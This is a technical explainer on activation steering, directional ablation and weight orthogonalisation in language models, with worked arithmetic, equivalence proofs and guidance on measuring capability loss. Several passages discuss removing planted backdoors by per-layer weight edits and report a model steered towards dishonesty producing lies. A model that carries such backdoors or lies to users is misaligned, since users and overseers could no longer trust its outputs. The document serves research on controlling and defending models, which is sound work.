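| Fine-tuned against it, vector subtracted | 0.96 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning changed corrigibility more than steering did, and using both changed it most. Training the model to choose flattering answers eliminated flattery from its free-form text, the opposite of the intended effect. Training against sycophancy did not change the sycophancy rating, while subtracting the vector more than halved it. Steering added to the effect of fine-tuning in both directions for only three of the seven behaviours.

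The comparison grew out of an argument on an internet forum. One of the method's developers had praised an early result in which steering reduced sycophancy further than Meta's own fine-tuning had. A sceptic replied that Meta had probably never trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy, in which case improving on Meta's model would not show what fine-tuning could achieve. The developers then ran a first version of the comparison and reported that steering outperformed fine-tuning and that the benefits of the two added up. Another commenter pointed out that in the new data fine-tuning had already removed nearly all the sycophancy, and steering had produced no measurable further reduction.

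The developers answered that their prediction had been about combining the methods, and that this test could not refute it because both methods had brought sycophancy close to zero, which left no room for a combined effect. They offered to repeat the experiment on harder questions. They also argued on theoretical grounds that once a model is nearly certain to answer A, it learns almost nothing from further training on that question. But its activations after reading A still differ from those after reading B, so the contrast still yields a vector. A critic thought that a fairer training procedure might close much of this gap. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns less from answers it already finds likely, whereas the mean difference counts every pair equally. Reweighting the training examples could make fine-tuning do the same.

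The critics were right about the narrow question, because a test with no sycophancy left to remove cannot show that steering removes more. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the fine-tuning settings and that better tuning would leave less for steering to add. Their results do show that a vector made from multiple-choice questions can affect free-form answers where one particular fine-tuning run did not.

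### Free-form text at higher strengths

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested whether steered models still write accurate, readable prose, which multiple-choice scores can't show. They had 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of the summaries at strengths from −5 to 5.

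Steering worked well for everything except toxicity. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 without steering. It rose to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2, and fell to −0.55 at −2. Text quality dropped substantially in all the models at strengths above 2 or below −2.

Braun and colleagues report that as steering strength increases, the summaries first begin to include invented facts that suit the target, such as happy events absent from the source article. At still higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the steering direction. The invented facts are more worrying because they are harder to notice than the repetition. A made-up happy event also raises the sentiment score, so a developer who tunes the strength by that score alone may choose a strength that produces more invented facts. Steering for sentiment caused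 much more fabrication than steering for readability, which mostly changes style. Repetition eventually lowers the target score. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5.

A vector that steers toward toxicity works against the model's training. Llama 8B produced almost no toxic text at strengths below 2, but its summaries were already getting worse above 1. When the toxicity score did rise, the output was often a loop of toxic words, so the higher score mostly reflects the model's failure to write coherent text.

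Two examples from Vogel show how little room there can be between a useful strength and a harmful one. In the vgel.me post, Mistral 7B is prompted for an excuse to give a boss for being late to work after a party. With an honesty vector at −2, the excuse is that the sky was green and the speaker went out on the moon. At −1.5, the excuse is that the party was a work event, which is at least a plausible lie. In the other example, from the documentation by vgel, the model is prompted for a television pitch with a vector for psychedelic style. At a strength of 1, the pitch is colourful and coherent. At 2.2, it starts well but turns into a long string of the letter "o", even though the program penalised repetition. A short sample could have missed this failure.

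In tests by Braun and colleagues, larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at steering strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones. The researchers think the extra layers can absorb more of the disturbance. If so, results from 1-billion or 7-billion-parameter models may overstate the damage in larger ones. A steering strength still needs to be tested on the model that will use it, with outputs as long as those it will produce in practice.

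### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector can have the right effect on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. In Braun's thesis this happened on about a third of test prompts, and Braun and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same problem. One possible cause is overshooting. In the worked example, adding (3, 4, 0) to an activation that already has a component of 4 raises that component to 9, which is as far above the sycophantic average as −6 is below the non-sycophantic one. Overshooting would fit Im and Li's finding that addition lowered the probability of the target answer when the model already favoured it. But it is unlikely to explain every reversal, because for some behaviours the pairs differ in inconsistent directions.

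One remedy is to steer only the tokens that need it. Braun and colleagues tried this by measuring each activation's position on the line between the averages of the two groups. If an activation was already past the average for the target behaviour, they did not steer that token. If the aim in the worked example were to reduce sycophancy, this rule would move an activation from 4 to −1 but leave one already below −1 unchanged. The rule is still crude because an activation at 0 would get the full push and end up at −5.

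In tests on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, this conditional steering damaged the text less but also weakened control over the target. Adding the vector at tokens that already looked aligned had therefore contributed to that control. Braun and colleagues suggest that conditional steering does less damage because it keeps the effect of steering from building up. By the middle of an answer, the earlier steered tokens may already have shifted the context far enough.

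### Why the length of the activation matters

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. In the worked example, subtracting (3, 4, 0) shortens the sycophantic activation from about 4.6 to 2.4 and lengthens the non-sycophantic one from 2.4 to 6.4. The same value of α therefore has different effects on different tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva studied the changes in length and direction separately in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

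In one test, classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as classifiers trained on the original activations, while those given only the length did little better than chance. Information about a concept such as sentiment therefore seems to lie almost entirely in the activation's direction. This supports methods that rotate an activation towards the concept while keeping its length fixed, which is meant to protect the quality of the text.

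To test that theory, Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with a form of addition that chooses α separately for each token. Both methods bring the activation to the same cosine similarity, γ, with the concept direction. If the activation has length r and starts with a cosine similarity of c, the strength that addition needs is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept (c = 0), reaching γ = 0.3 requires adding a vector about 0.31 times as long as the activation, which makes the result 5% longer. Reaching γ = 0.7 requires a vector 0.98 times as long and makes the result 40% longer. Rotation to γ = 0.7 keeps the original length but shrinks the component perpendicular to the concept by 29%.

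Rotation did much more harm at high values of γ, where it greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Addition with matched strengths often kept perplexity lower. The researchers then held the direction fixed at γ = 0.7 and changed only the length. Making the rotated activation 1.2 times as long as the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths they tried. Length therefore affected the model's fluency much more than it affected how well the steering worked.

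Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little capacity left for other information. This explanation seems incomplete, because the next layer rescales its input, so two activations that differ only in length give it the same information. Length can matter only later, when the layers add their outputs to the stream, because the same output changes a short activation more than a long one. A longer activation may therefore help by limiting how far the later layers can carry the disturbance.

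The result also does not extend to ordinary addition with one strength for all tokens, where Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring each activation's original length afterwards made very little difference. They steered at only one layer, about three quarters of the way through each model, and they offer no rule for choosing the best length in a new model. With ordinary addition, it is more useful to record how far each activation's direction and length have moved, because the same α can be a small change for one token and an extreme change for another.

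## Removing the direction by editing the weights

Directional ablation, unlike a constant subtraction, removes from each activation only its own component along the direction:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here r̂ is the unit direction written d in earlier formulas, and r̂ᵀh is its dot product with the activation. In the worked example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sycophantic average, (4, 2, 1), has a component of 4 along r̂, and the ordinary, non-sycophantic average, (1, −2, 1), has a component of −1. Ablation subtracts 4r̂ from the first and adds r̂ to the second, so both become (1.6, −1.2, 1). This moves the ordinary average by 1 unit, compared with 5 when the steering vector was subtracted.

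Weight orthogonalisation achieves the same thing by editing each output matrix W:

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

When a layer multiplies its internal vector z by W, the result is a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of z. The row r̂ᵀW lists each column's component along r̂, and the edit subtracts that multiple of r̂ from the column. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the column (2, 1, 0) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r̂, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose component is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. After every column is edited this way, the layer's output has no component along r̂, whatever its input.

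The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the model needs no extra memory or running time (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*).

### Why the two operations are equivalent

The following proof, which extends the one by Arditi and colleagues to biases, compares two copies of a model one write to the residual stream at a time. The first copy keeps its original weights, and software ablates r̂ from the residual stream after the embedding, each attention block and each MLP. In the second copy, an engineer has instead orthogonalised the embedding matrix, all attention and MLP output matrices and all output biases against r̂. An edited bias is b′ = b − r̂(r̂ᵀb).

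1. The embedding matrix supplies a vector e for each token. The first copy ablates it to e − r̂(r̂ᵀe), which is exactly the vector stored in the second copy's edited matrix. Both copies therefore start with the same activation, and it has no component along r̂.
2. Suppose that both copies have the same activation h for every token before some block, and that r̂ᵀh = 0. The block reads the same input in both, so it computes the same internal vector z.
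3. The first copy adds Wz + b to the stream and ablates the total, which gives (h + Wz + b) − r̂r̂ᵀ(h + Wz + b).
4. Grouping the terms gives [h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)] + [W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)]z + [b − r̂(r̂ᵀb)]. Since r̂ᵀh = 0, this is h + W′z + b′, which is what the second copy computes.
5. The new activation is again the same in both copies and has no component along r̂, so steps 2 to 4 apply to the next block, and so on to the last layer.

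The two copies therefore give the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding. The proof requires only that each block give the same z for the same input, so it holds even though attention and MLPs are not linear.

Wang and colleagues give a shorter argument. Removing the direction from a block's output before adding it to the residual stream is equivalent to editing that block's matrix, and this holds for each matrix separately. However, editing only the blocks' matrices leaves in place any component along the direction that the embedding matrix has already put in the stream.

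### Editing some layers, or using a different direction in each

Editing one layer's output matrices can stop that layer from adding to the residual stream's component along r̂, but it cannot remove what the embedding and earlier layers have already added. Suppose the embedding contributes 1 to this component, layers 1 to 12 contribute 2, and layer 13 contributes 1, for a total of 4. Run-time ablation after layer 13 reduces the component to 0, while orthogonalising layer 13 alone reduces it to 3.

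A partial edit can even increase the component along r̂. If layer 20 normally writes −2 along r̂ to cancel part of what earlier layers wrote, orthogonalising layer 20 but not the earlier layers removes that cancellation. The same problems arise when an engineer edits every layer but misses one of the matrices. A LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices that some fine-tuning methods train alongside a large one, is easy to miss. If the software keeps the adapter separate, the adapter can still write along r̂ after the engineer edits the large matrix. Merging the adapter into the large matrix before the edit avoids this.

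Using a different direction for each layer also breaks the proof. Suppose layer 1's direction is (1, 0) and layer 2's is (0.6, 0.8). After its edit, layer 1 can still write (0, 5), which has no component along its own direction but a component of 4 along layer 2's. Editing layer 2 does not remove that component, so r̂ᵀh is no longer 0 in step 4 of the proof. Run-time ablation at layer 2 would remove it. An engineer could orthogonalise every matrix against every layer's direction, but in a 30-layer model this could remove 30 dimensions from the stream instead of one.

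*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) removes planted backdoors by editing only layers 12 to 34 and using a separate direction for each layer. Both choices depart from the proof. Separate directions may suit a behaviour whose direction changes from layer to layer. But ablating those directions at run time would not predict exactly what the edited model does, so the edited model needs its own tests.

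Editing one layer changes the input to every later layer, so a later layer's activations can drift even along directions that its own edit preserves. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order and recompute the activations after each edit. They then make a second change to that layer's MLP output matrix to bring the activations back towards their original values along the directions they want to keep.

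### Normalisation after the output matrix

The proof assumes that a block adds Wz + b directly to the stream. Some models normalise the block's output first. *Peri-LN* (2025), a study of where normalisation works best, writes this arrangement as follows for an MLP:

a = MLP(Norm(x)), o = x + Norm(a)

The inner normalisation changes only the MLP's input, so it does not affect the proof, but the outer one does. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. Dividing the whole vector by one number cannot create a component along r̂, but multiplying its entries by different numbers can. With gains of 1, 2 and 1, for example, the edited column (0.8, −0.6, 0) becomes (0.8, −1.2, 0), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so the layer can write along r̂ again.

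The problem depends on the model family. According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), Google's first Gemma models and Qwen3.5-4B normalise only the inputs to their blocks, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 also normalise the outputs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists GLM-4 9B as normalising both and OLMo 2 as normalising only outputs. In Gemma 2 and GLM-4, the gains after the MLP grow almost steadily with depth. That growth would be harmless if every entry in a layer had the same gain, because only differences between entries can change a vector's direction.

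An engineer can allow for the gains in the edit. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, and none of them is zero, the formula is

W′ = W − Γ⁻¹r̂(r̂ᵀΓW)

With the same gains, this changes the original column (2, 1, 0) to (0.32, −0.12, 0). Applying the gains gives (0.32, −0.24, 0), which has no component along r̂. Gemma 2 applies a gain of 1 plus the stored number, so that sum is the gain to use in the formula.

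Even this version is not exactly equivalent to run-time ablation. Removing a component usually makes the block's output shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the rest of the output enters the stream slightly larger than it would under run-time ablation. The difference should be small unless the block writes mostly along r̂. Kim and colleagues allow for Gemma's normalisation with a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes, but they describe it only for the second change, which corrects drift. Their main edit, as written, does not account for the gains, so it may leave some of the backdoor direction in Gemma's stream.

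Gains can also cause a problem at the end of the model. Some models reuse the embedding matrix to turn the last activation into a score for each possible next token. A normalisation with gains usually comes just before this step and can give the activation a component along r̂. The edited matrix ignores that component, so its scores can differ from the original matrix's. Without the normalisation, the activation would have no component along r̂, and the edit would not affect the scores. Keeping an unedited copy of the matrix for scoring avoids the problem.

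### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs called experts replace a layer's single MLP. A router chooses a few of them for each token and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight pₑ. The layer therefore writes

Σₑ pₑWₑzₑ

If the engineer orthogonalises every expert's output matrix Wₑ, no expert's output has a component along r̂, so their weighted sum has none either, whatever weights the router assigns. The router receives the same activations in the edited model as in the ablated one, so it also chooses the same experts. Editing the weights is therefore still equivalent to ablation, but the engineer has far more matrices to edit. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a Gemma 4 model with 30 layers of 128 experts, which makes 3,840 expert output matrices, although the model uses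 only eight experts per layer for any one token.

Leaving some experts unedited would break the equivalence only for tokens that use those experts, so a short test may not reveal the mistake. The mistake could be serious for a planted backdoor if the trigger sends tokens to experts that ordinary text rarely uses.

Gemma's mixture-of-experts models also have the normalisation problem. *Training-Free Halving* reports that the model multiplies each expert's output by one learned number, which is harmless because it scales every entry equally. But *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) shows that Gemma then normalises the combined output with a separate gain for each entry, so the engineer has to use the formula with Γ for every expert. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smaller Gemma 4 models also use per-layer embeddings, which are extra embedding tables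 for individual layers. An engineer should therefore check the code of these models for everything that writes to the stream before relying on the equivalence.

### When zero is not the neutral value

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to 0, but activations without the behaviour may normally have a different value, such as −1 in the worked example. The error there is small, but the method does not limit it. If the averages had components of 25 and 20 instead of 4 and −1, the mean difference would be the same, because the subtraction cancels any shift that both groups share. Subtracting the steering vector would still move the ordinary average by 5, but ablation would now move it by 20. Ablation therefore changes ordinary activations less than subtraction does only when their usual component is close to zero.

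Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero is often not a neutral baseline in practice, because typical activations can lie far from the origin and most behaviours are normally present to some degree. They add that erasing all the linear information about a concept does not guarantee that the model can use the resulting activation. In one recurrent language model, ablation alone produced nonsense, while a version that corrected for the offset from the origin produced coherent text. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in that model, though not in Llama 2.

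*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports that activations after a model's last layer cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin. In the three models where Dang and Ngo measured this, the absolute cosine similarity between the average ordinary activation and the average of all activations was between 0.83 and 0.99. If r̂ overlaps this shared direction, nearly every activation has a component along r̂, so ablation changes nearly every activation. Dang and Ngo measure the overlap, ω, as the absolute cosine similarity between r̂ and the average ordinary activation. In the worked example, the average ordinary activation has a length of √6, so ω is 1/√6, or about 0.41.

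A large overlap causes two problems. The edit disturbs ordinary text, and part of the unit vector r̂ points along something both groups share instead of what separates them. Changing the strength of the ablation does not help, because it scales the wanted and unwanted effects together. Dang and Ngo's exact account of how the ablation changes the model's token scores applies only after the last layer, but the arithmetic of projection is the same at every layer.

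### Two ways to correct the offset

One remedy is to ablate the component and then restore its ordinary average. If m is the average activation without the behaviour, the formula is

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + r̂(r̂ᵀm)

In the worked example, every activation ends up with a component of −1. The ordinary average stays where it was, and the sycophantic average moves to the same point.

Marshall and colleagues add a term, α times the mean-difference vector, which lets the user choose the activations' component along r̂. At α = 0 every activation has the ordinary component of −1, at α = 1 it has the sycophantic component of 4, and at α = 0.5 it has 1.5. As with plain ablation, the model loses any information carried by differences along r̂. In their tests, the model's behaviour still depended somewhat on the prompt.

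Restoring the average component along r̂ means adding a constant, so editing matrices is not enough. The engineer can add c₀r̂ to every token's embedding and (c₁ − c₀)r̂ to the first layer's output bias, where c₀ and c₁ are the average components after the embedding and after the first layer. Later layers follow the same pattern. The edited matrices add nothing along r̂, so the component after each layer then equals its average exactly.

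The other remedy keeps zero as the target and changes the direction. Dang and Ngo subtract from r̂ its projection onto the ordinary average, then rescale the result to length 1:

u = (r̂ − m̂(m̂ᵀr̂)) / √(1 − ω²)

Here m̂ is the unit vector along m. In the worked example, u is about (0.84, 0.51, 0.18). The ordinary average has no component along u, so ablation leaves it unchanged. The sycophantic average has a component of 4.56 along u, and ablation changes it to about (0.17, −0.33, 0.17), which points the same way as the ordinary average but is only a sixth as long. The two lengths would be much closer in a model whose ordinary average is long compared with the difference between the groups.

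The following table compares the operations by their effect on the two averages, measured along the original r̂.

| Operation | Sycophantic average | Ordinary average | How far the ordinary average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Subtract the steering vector | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Ablate r̂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate r̂ and restore the ordinary average | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate u instead of r̂ | −0.17 | −1 | 0 |

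Both remedies leave the ordinary average unchanged, but they can differ on individual activations. For example, (2, −4, 2) points the same way as the ordinary average and is twice as long. Its component along r̂ is −2, which the first remedy changes to −1 and the second leaves alone. Dang and Ngo show that, in general, the first remedy's effect also depends on how far an ordinary activation extends along the shared direction, while the second's does not. But the first makes a larger change to activations that contain the behaviour, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ω²) on average. In the example, the change is 5 for the first remedy and 4.56 for the second. When ω is close to zero, the two remedies are almost the same.

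The second remedy is easier to store, because it is ordinary weight orthogonalisation with u in place of r̂. But the third entry of u is 0.18, whereas that of r̂ was zero, so the edit now interferes with whatever the third number represents, and the averages do not show this. The equivalence proof also assumes one direction for the whole model, but the ordinary average changes from layer to layer, so a direction perpendicular to it at layer 13 may not be perpendicular to it at layer 25. Kim and colleagues solve this problem by making each layer's direction perpendicular to that layer's own ordinary average, but the edit is then no longer exactly equivalent to run-time ablation.

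### What removal cannot do, and partial removal

Weight orthogonalisation can only remove what is already in the model, so a developer who wants a model to be more cautious or more formal needs to add a steering vector or use another method. The basic edit also has no setting for strength.

Any method that removes a single direction has a further limit. It changes an activation in proportion to the activation's component along that direction, so it removes little at any one token if a behaviour depends on many directions, or on small components spread over a long answer. Dang and Ngo point out that raising the strength to compensate increases the disturbance to ordinary text by the same factor.

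A factor s between 0 and 1 gives the edit a strength setting:

W′ = W − s·r̂(r̂ᵀW)

With s = 0.5, the column (2, 1, 0) becomes (1.4, 0.2, 0), and its component along r̂ falls from 2 to 1. If the engineer makes this edit to every matrix, and the layers otherwise compute the same internal vectors, the total component also halves. The sycophantic average moves from 4 to 2 and the ordinary average from −1 to −0.5. The gap between them shrinks from 5 to 2.5, so the model keeps some of the information that separates them.

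Partial removal in the weights differs from partial ablation of the stream at run time. The weight edit shrinks each write once, while run-time ablation shrinks the running total again after every block. Suppose three successive blocks write 2, 1 and 1 along r̂, for a total of 4. Halving each write in the weights gives a total of 2. Halving the stream at run time leaves 1 after the first block, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 after the second, and 1 again after the third. In a model with 32 layers and two blocks per layer, removing 10% after each block at run time would leave about 0.1% of what the embedding wrote along r̂. A value of s chosen in run-time tests can therefore remove far too little when applied to the weights. To make the two match, the run-time software has to shrink the embedding once and shrink each block's output before adding it to the stream.

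Partial removal also pulls the component towards zero, so it has the offset problem in a milder form. Shrinking only the difference from the ordinary average avoids this:

h′ = h − s·r̂(r̂ᵀh − r̂ᵀm)

With s = 0.5, the sycophantic average moves from 4 to 1.5 and the ordinary average stays at −1.

Despite its name, the "partial orthogonalisation" of Wang and colleagues ablates a direction completely. They start with two directions, one for a behaviour they want to remove and one for a related behaviour they want to keep. A factor, λ, sets how much of the second direction they subtract from the first to get the direction they ablate.

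A partial edit is also easier to undo. Anyone who knows r̂ and s can recover the original matrix from the edited one, because the component along r̂ is smaller by a known factor. After full removal, that component is zero in every column, so the edited file no longer contains the information needed to restore it. A developer who may want to reverse the edit should keep the original model or save the row r̂ᵀW for each matrix, which is one number per column.

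## How to measure what a change costs in capability

Any method looks harmless at a low enough strength. A fair comparison of steering and orthogonalisation therefore sets the same target for behaviour change, then measures how much capability the model loses with each method. The invented figures below describe how two methods reduce a model's sycophancy and how the model scores on a mathematics test.

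| Method (invented figures) | Strength | Fall in sycophantic answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 points | 80% |
| Activation addition | 0.5 | 5 points | 80% |
| Activation addition | 1 | 20 points | 78% |
| Activation addition | 2 | 40 points | 70% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.5 | 10 points | 79% |
| Full orthogonalisation | 1 | 30 points | 76% |

At a strength of 1, addition lowers the capability score by 2 points and orthogonalisation lowers it by 4, but orthogonalisation also removes more sycophancy (30 points, against 20 for addition). To remove 30 points, addition would need a strength of about 1.5. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring rows gives a score of 74% at that strength, a drop of 6 points, compared with 4 for orthogonalisation. A real experiment should measure addition at 1.5 rather than interpolate, because damage often grows faster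 at high strengths.

Full orthogonalisation has no strength setting, so the simplest procedure is to measure its effect on behaviour first, then adjust the steering strength until adding the steering vector has the same effect.

### How matching can go wrong

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) compares steering in ordinary and quantised models at matched effect. The target was a fraction, usually half, of the largest effect measured at any strength. This worked for sentiment but failed for the length of a model's reasoning. Very strong steering made the models write nothing, which counted as a length of zero and was the largest measured effect in three of the four models. The strength chosen to match the target was therefore close to the strength at which outputs collapsed. Where at least 30% of outputs failed at a neighbouring strength, the measured loss in mathematics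 averaged 53 points, compared with 8 points where fewer than 5% failed. Bhandari and Wade fixed the method by excluding any strength at which more than 10% of outputs failed.

Measuring a reduction in sycophancy has the same problem. If the model only repeats words, its output contains no agreement with the user, and a rater may count that as a success, so broken outputs should be counted separately.

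Researchers can also compare methods without matching them at a single point. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) fixes the largest acceptable loss and looks for the strongest effect within that limit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots side effects against the target effect at every strength. If one method has fewer side effects at every level of the target effect, the choice of matching point doesn't matter. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much change the job requires. As with the layer, researchers should choose the strength using examples that aren't in the final test. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), for instance, chooses it on half of its instructions and reports results on the other half.

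### What each measure misses

MMLU, one of the most widely used capability tests, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Evaluation software often scores a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. With this method the model writes no text, so a model whose writing would become incoherent after two sentences can still score well.

The result also depends on which tokens the steering changes. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength, but it fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every position. Weight orthogonalisation affects every token of the question, while addition after the prompt affects only the end of it, so a test like MMLU would favour addition even if the steered model wrote much worse answers.

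Multiple-choice tests can still detect damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards honesty at every token lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, the largest loss on any of three benchmarks. The same questions become more demanding if the model has to write out its reasoning. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model do this while steering it with a method that adjusts selected internal features instead of adding a mean difference. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46%, and the average coherence rating from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5.

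Written answers are more demanding because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token had a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that ruined the answer, a one-token answer would avoid such a mistake 99.9% of the time, a 300-token answer 74% of the time and a 3,000-token answer 5% of the time. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the decline is usually less steep. Tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems) measure this kind of damage, but only in subjects where software can check the answer.

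Scores also depend on the software that reads the model's final answers. Bhandari and Wade found that their software had been misreading answers, and correcting it changed the marks of 1,644 of them. If steering makes a model wordier, the model may lose marks by reaching the length limit before it finishes an answer, even if its reasoning is no worse. Unfinished answers should therefore be counted separately.

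Tests of instruction following, such as IFEval, use a program to check requirements like a word limit. An answer can meet the limit and still be wrong or irrelevant, so Yang and colleagues also have another language model judge whether each answer addresses the request. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F), 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F). Each rating runs from 0 to 2, and the score is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give the same score, 1.5, as ratings of 1, 2 and 2, so a strong effect with some loss of relevance scores the same as a weaker effect with none. Comparing methods at matched effect therefore requires keeping the ratings separate.

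Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each actual next token. It can be measured on ordinary text, without test questions. Raj measured it on 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model and found that it rose with the size of the intervention more consistently than errors on GSM8K did (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.57). The measure takes little compute and detects small changes. However, the model always predicts the next token of correct, human-written text, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Because the loss is an average, a large error on a few important tokens, such as the digits of an answer, may barely raise it.

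Web text is unlike a chat assistant's usual output, so a closer test is to have the unmodified model answer ordinary prompts and then measure the changed model's loss on those answers. If the changed model wrote the answers itself, the test could miss repetition, because a loop of repeated words is easy to predict and gets a low loss. Repetition needs its own measure. Braun and colleagues used the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct, which was the most sensitive of their measures of intrinsic text quality at moderate steering strengths.

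KL divergence compares the two models' full sets of next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, q(t) is the changed model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the original model samples its answers from its unaltered probabilities, the changed model's expected rise in loss on those answers equals the KL divergence, so the two measures provide largely the same information.

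KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities change, and it counts good and bad changes alike. Suppose the original model chooses equally between "big" and "large", and the changed model prefers "big" nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.51, although the meaning is the same. If the probability of a correct digit falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and one wrong digit takes up the difference, the divergence is only 0.23. The measure suits backdoor removal, where answers to ordinary prompts shouldn't change at all, and Kim and colleagues use it this way alongside tests of capability and safety. For sycophancy, the prompts should not invite flattery, since otherwise the intended change counts as damage.

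### How many questions a test needs

Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on ten questions from each MMLU subject, 570 in all. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. It is largest when p is 0.5. With 570 questions, that gives √(0.25/570) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. A one-point loss would be invisible.

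Panickssery and colleagues in fact averaged the probability of the correct answer, which is less noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 570 questions, the standard error would then be 1.2 points, which is still too large.

A better approach is to give both models the same questions and analyse the change on each one. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

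n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here δ is the loss to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For right-or-wrong scores, V = a + b − (a − b)², where a is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b is the share that go from wrong to right. If a is 3% and b is 2%, the net loss is one percentage point and V is 0.0499.

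| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a one-point loss |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each model, accuracy near 50% | About 39,200 per model |
| Same questions, 12% of answers change between right and wrong | About 9,400 |
| Same questions, 5% of answers change between right and wrong | About 3,900 |

The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, enough for either paired comparison. With 570 paired questions and 5% of the answers changing, a comparison would reliably detect only losses of about 2.6 points or more.

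Researchers should report how many outcomes a change corrects and how many it spoils, as well as the net score, because the net score can be near zero even when many outcomes change. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning on an artificial search task, stronger steering often changed more outcomes, correcting some and spoiling others.

Written answers add more noise, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Sampling several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Results also vary with the examples in the contrast set, so Bhandari and Wade repeated each experiment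 five times, drawing new examples and computing a new vector each time.

Failing to detect a loss doesn't prove that there is none. Bhandari and Wade call two losses in capability equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within 3 points of zero. Raj passes a steered model only if the lower end of its confidence interval stays within the permitted loss on each of three multiple-choice tests. On new questions, 9 of 24 steering settings kept both their effect and their capability when the limit was one point, and 40 of 55 did when it was three. Each test had between 1,172 and 1,500 new questions, and Raj acknowledges that some failures at the one-point limit may reflect sampling noise instead of real damage.

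### Controls

The unmodified model should answer the same questions as the modified one, with the same software and settings. If the steered model is quantised, the unmodified model has to be quantised too. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral 7B lost 18 points on GSM8K from 4-bit quantisation alone.

Testing a random direction as well helps to separate damage caused by the chosen direction from damage that any change of that size would cause. For addition, the random vector should have the same length as the steering vector. Raj also tried vectors made from pairs with randomly swapped labels, and random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. None of these controls had much effect on the target behaviour.

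Randomly swapping the labels within contrast pairs does not produce a fully neutral control vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that about a quarter of the vectors made this way had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real steering vector. If every pair differed by the same vector, random swaps would only shrink or reverse the average difference, and rescaling it would give back the original vector or its opposite.

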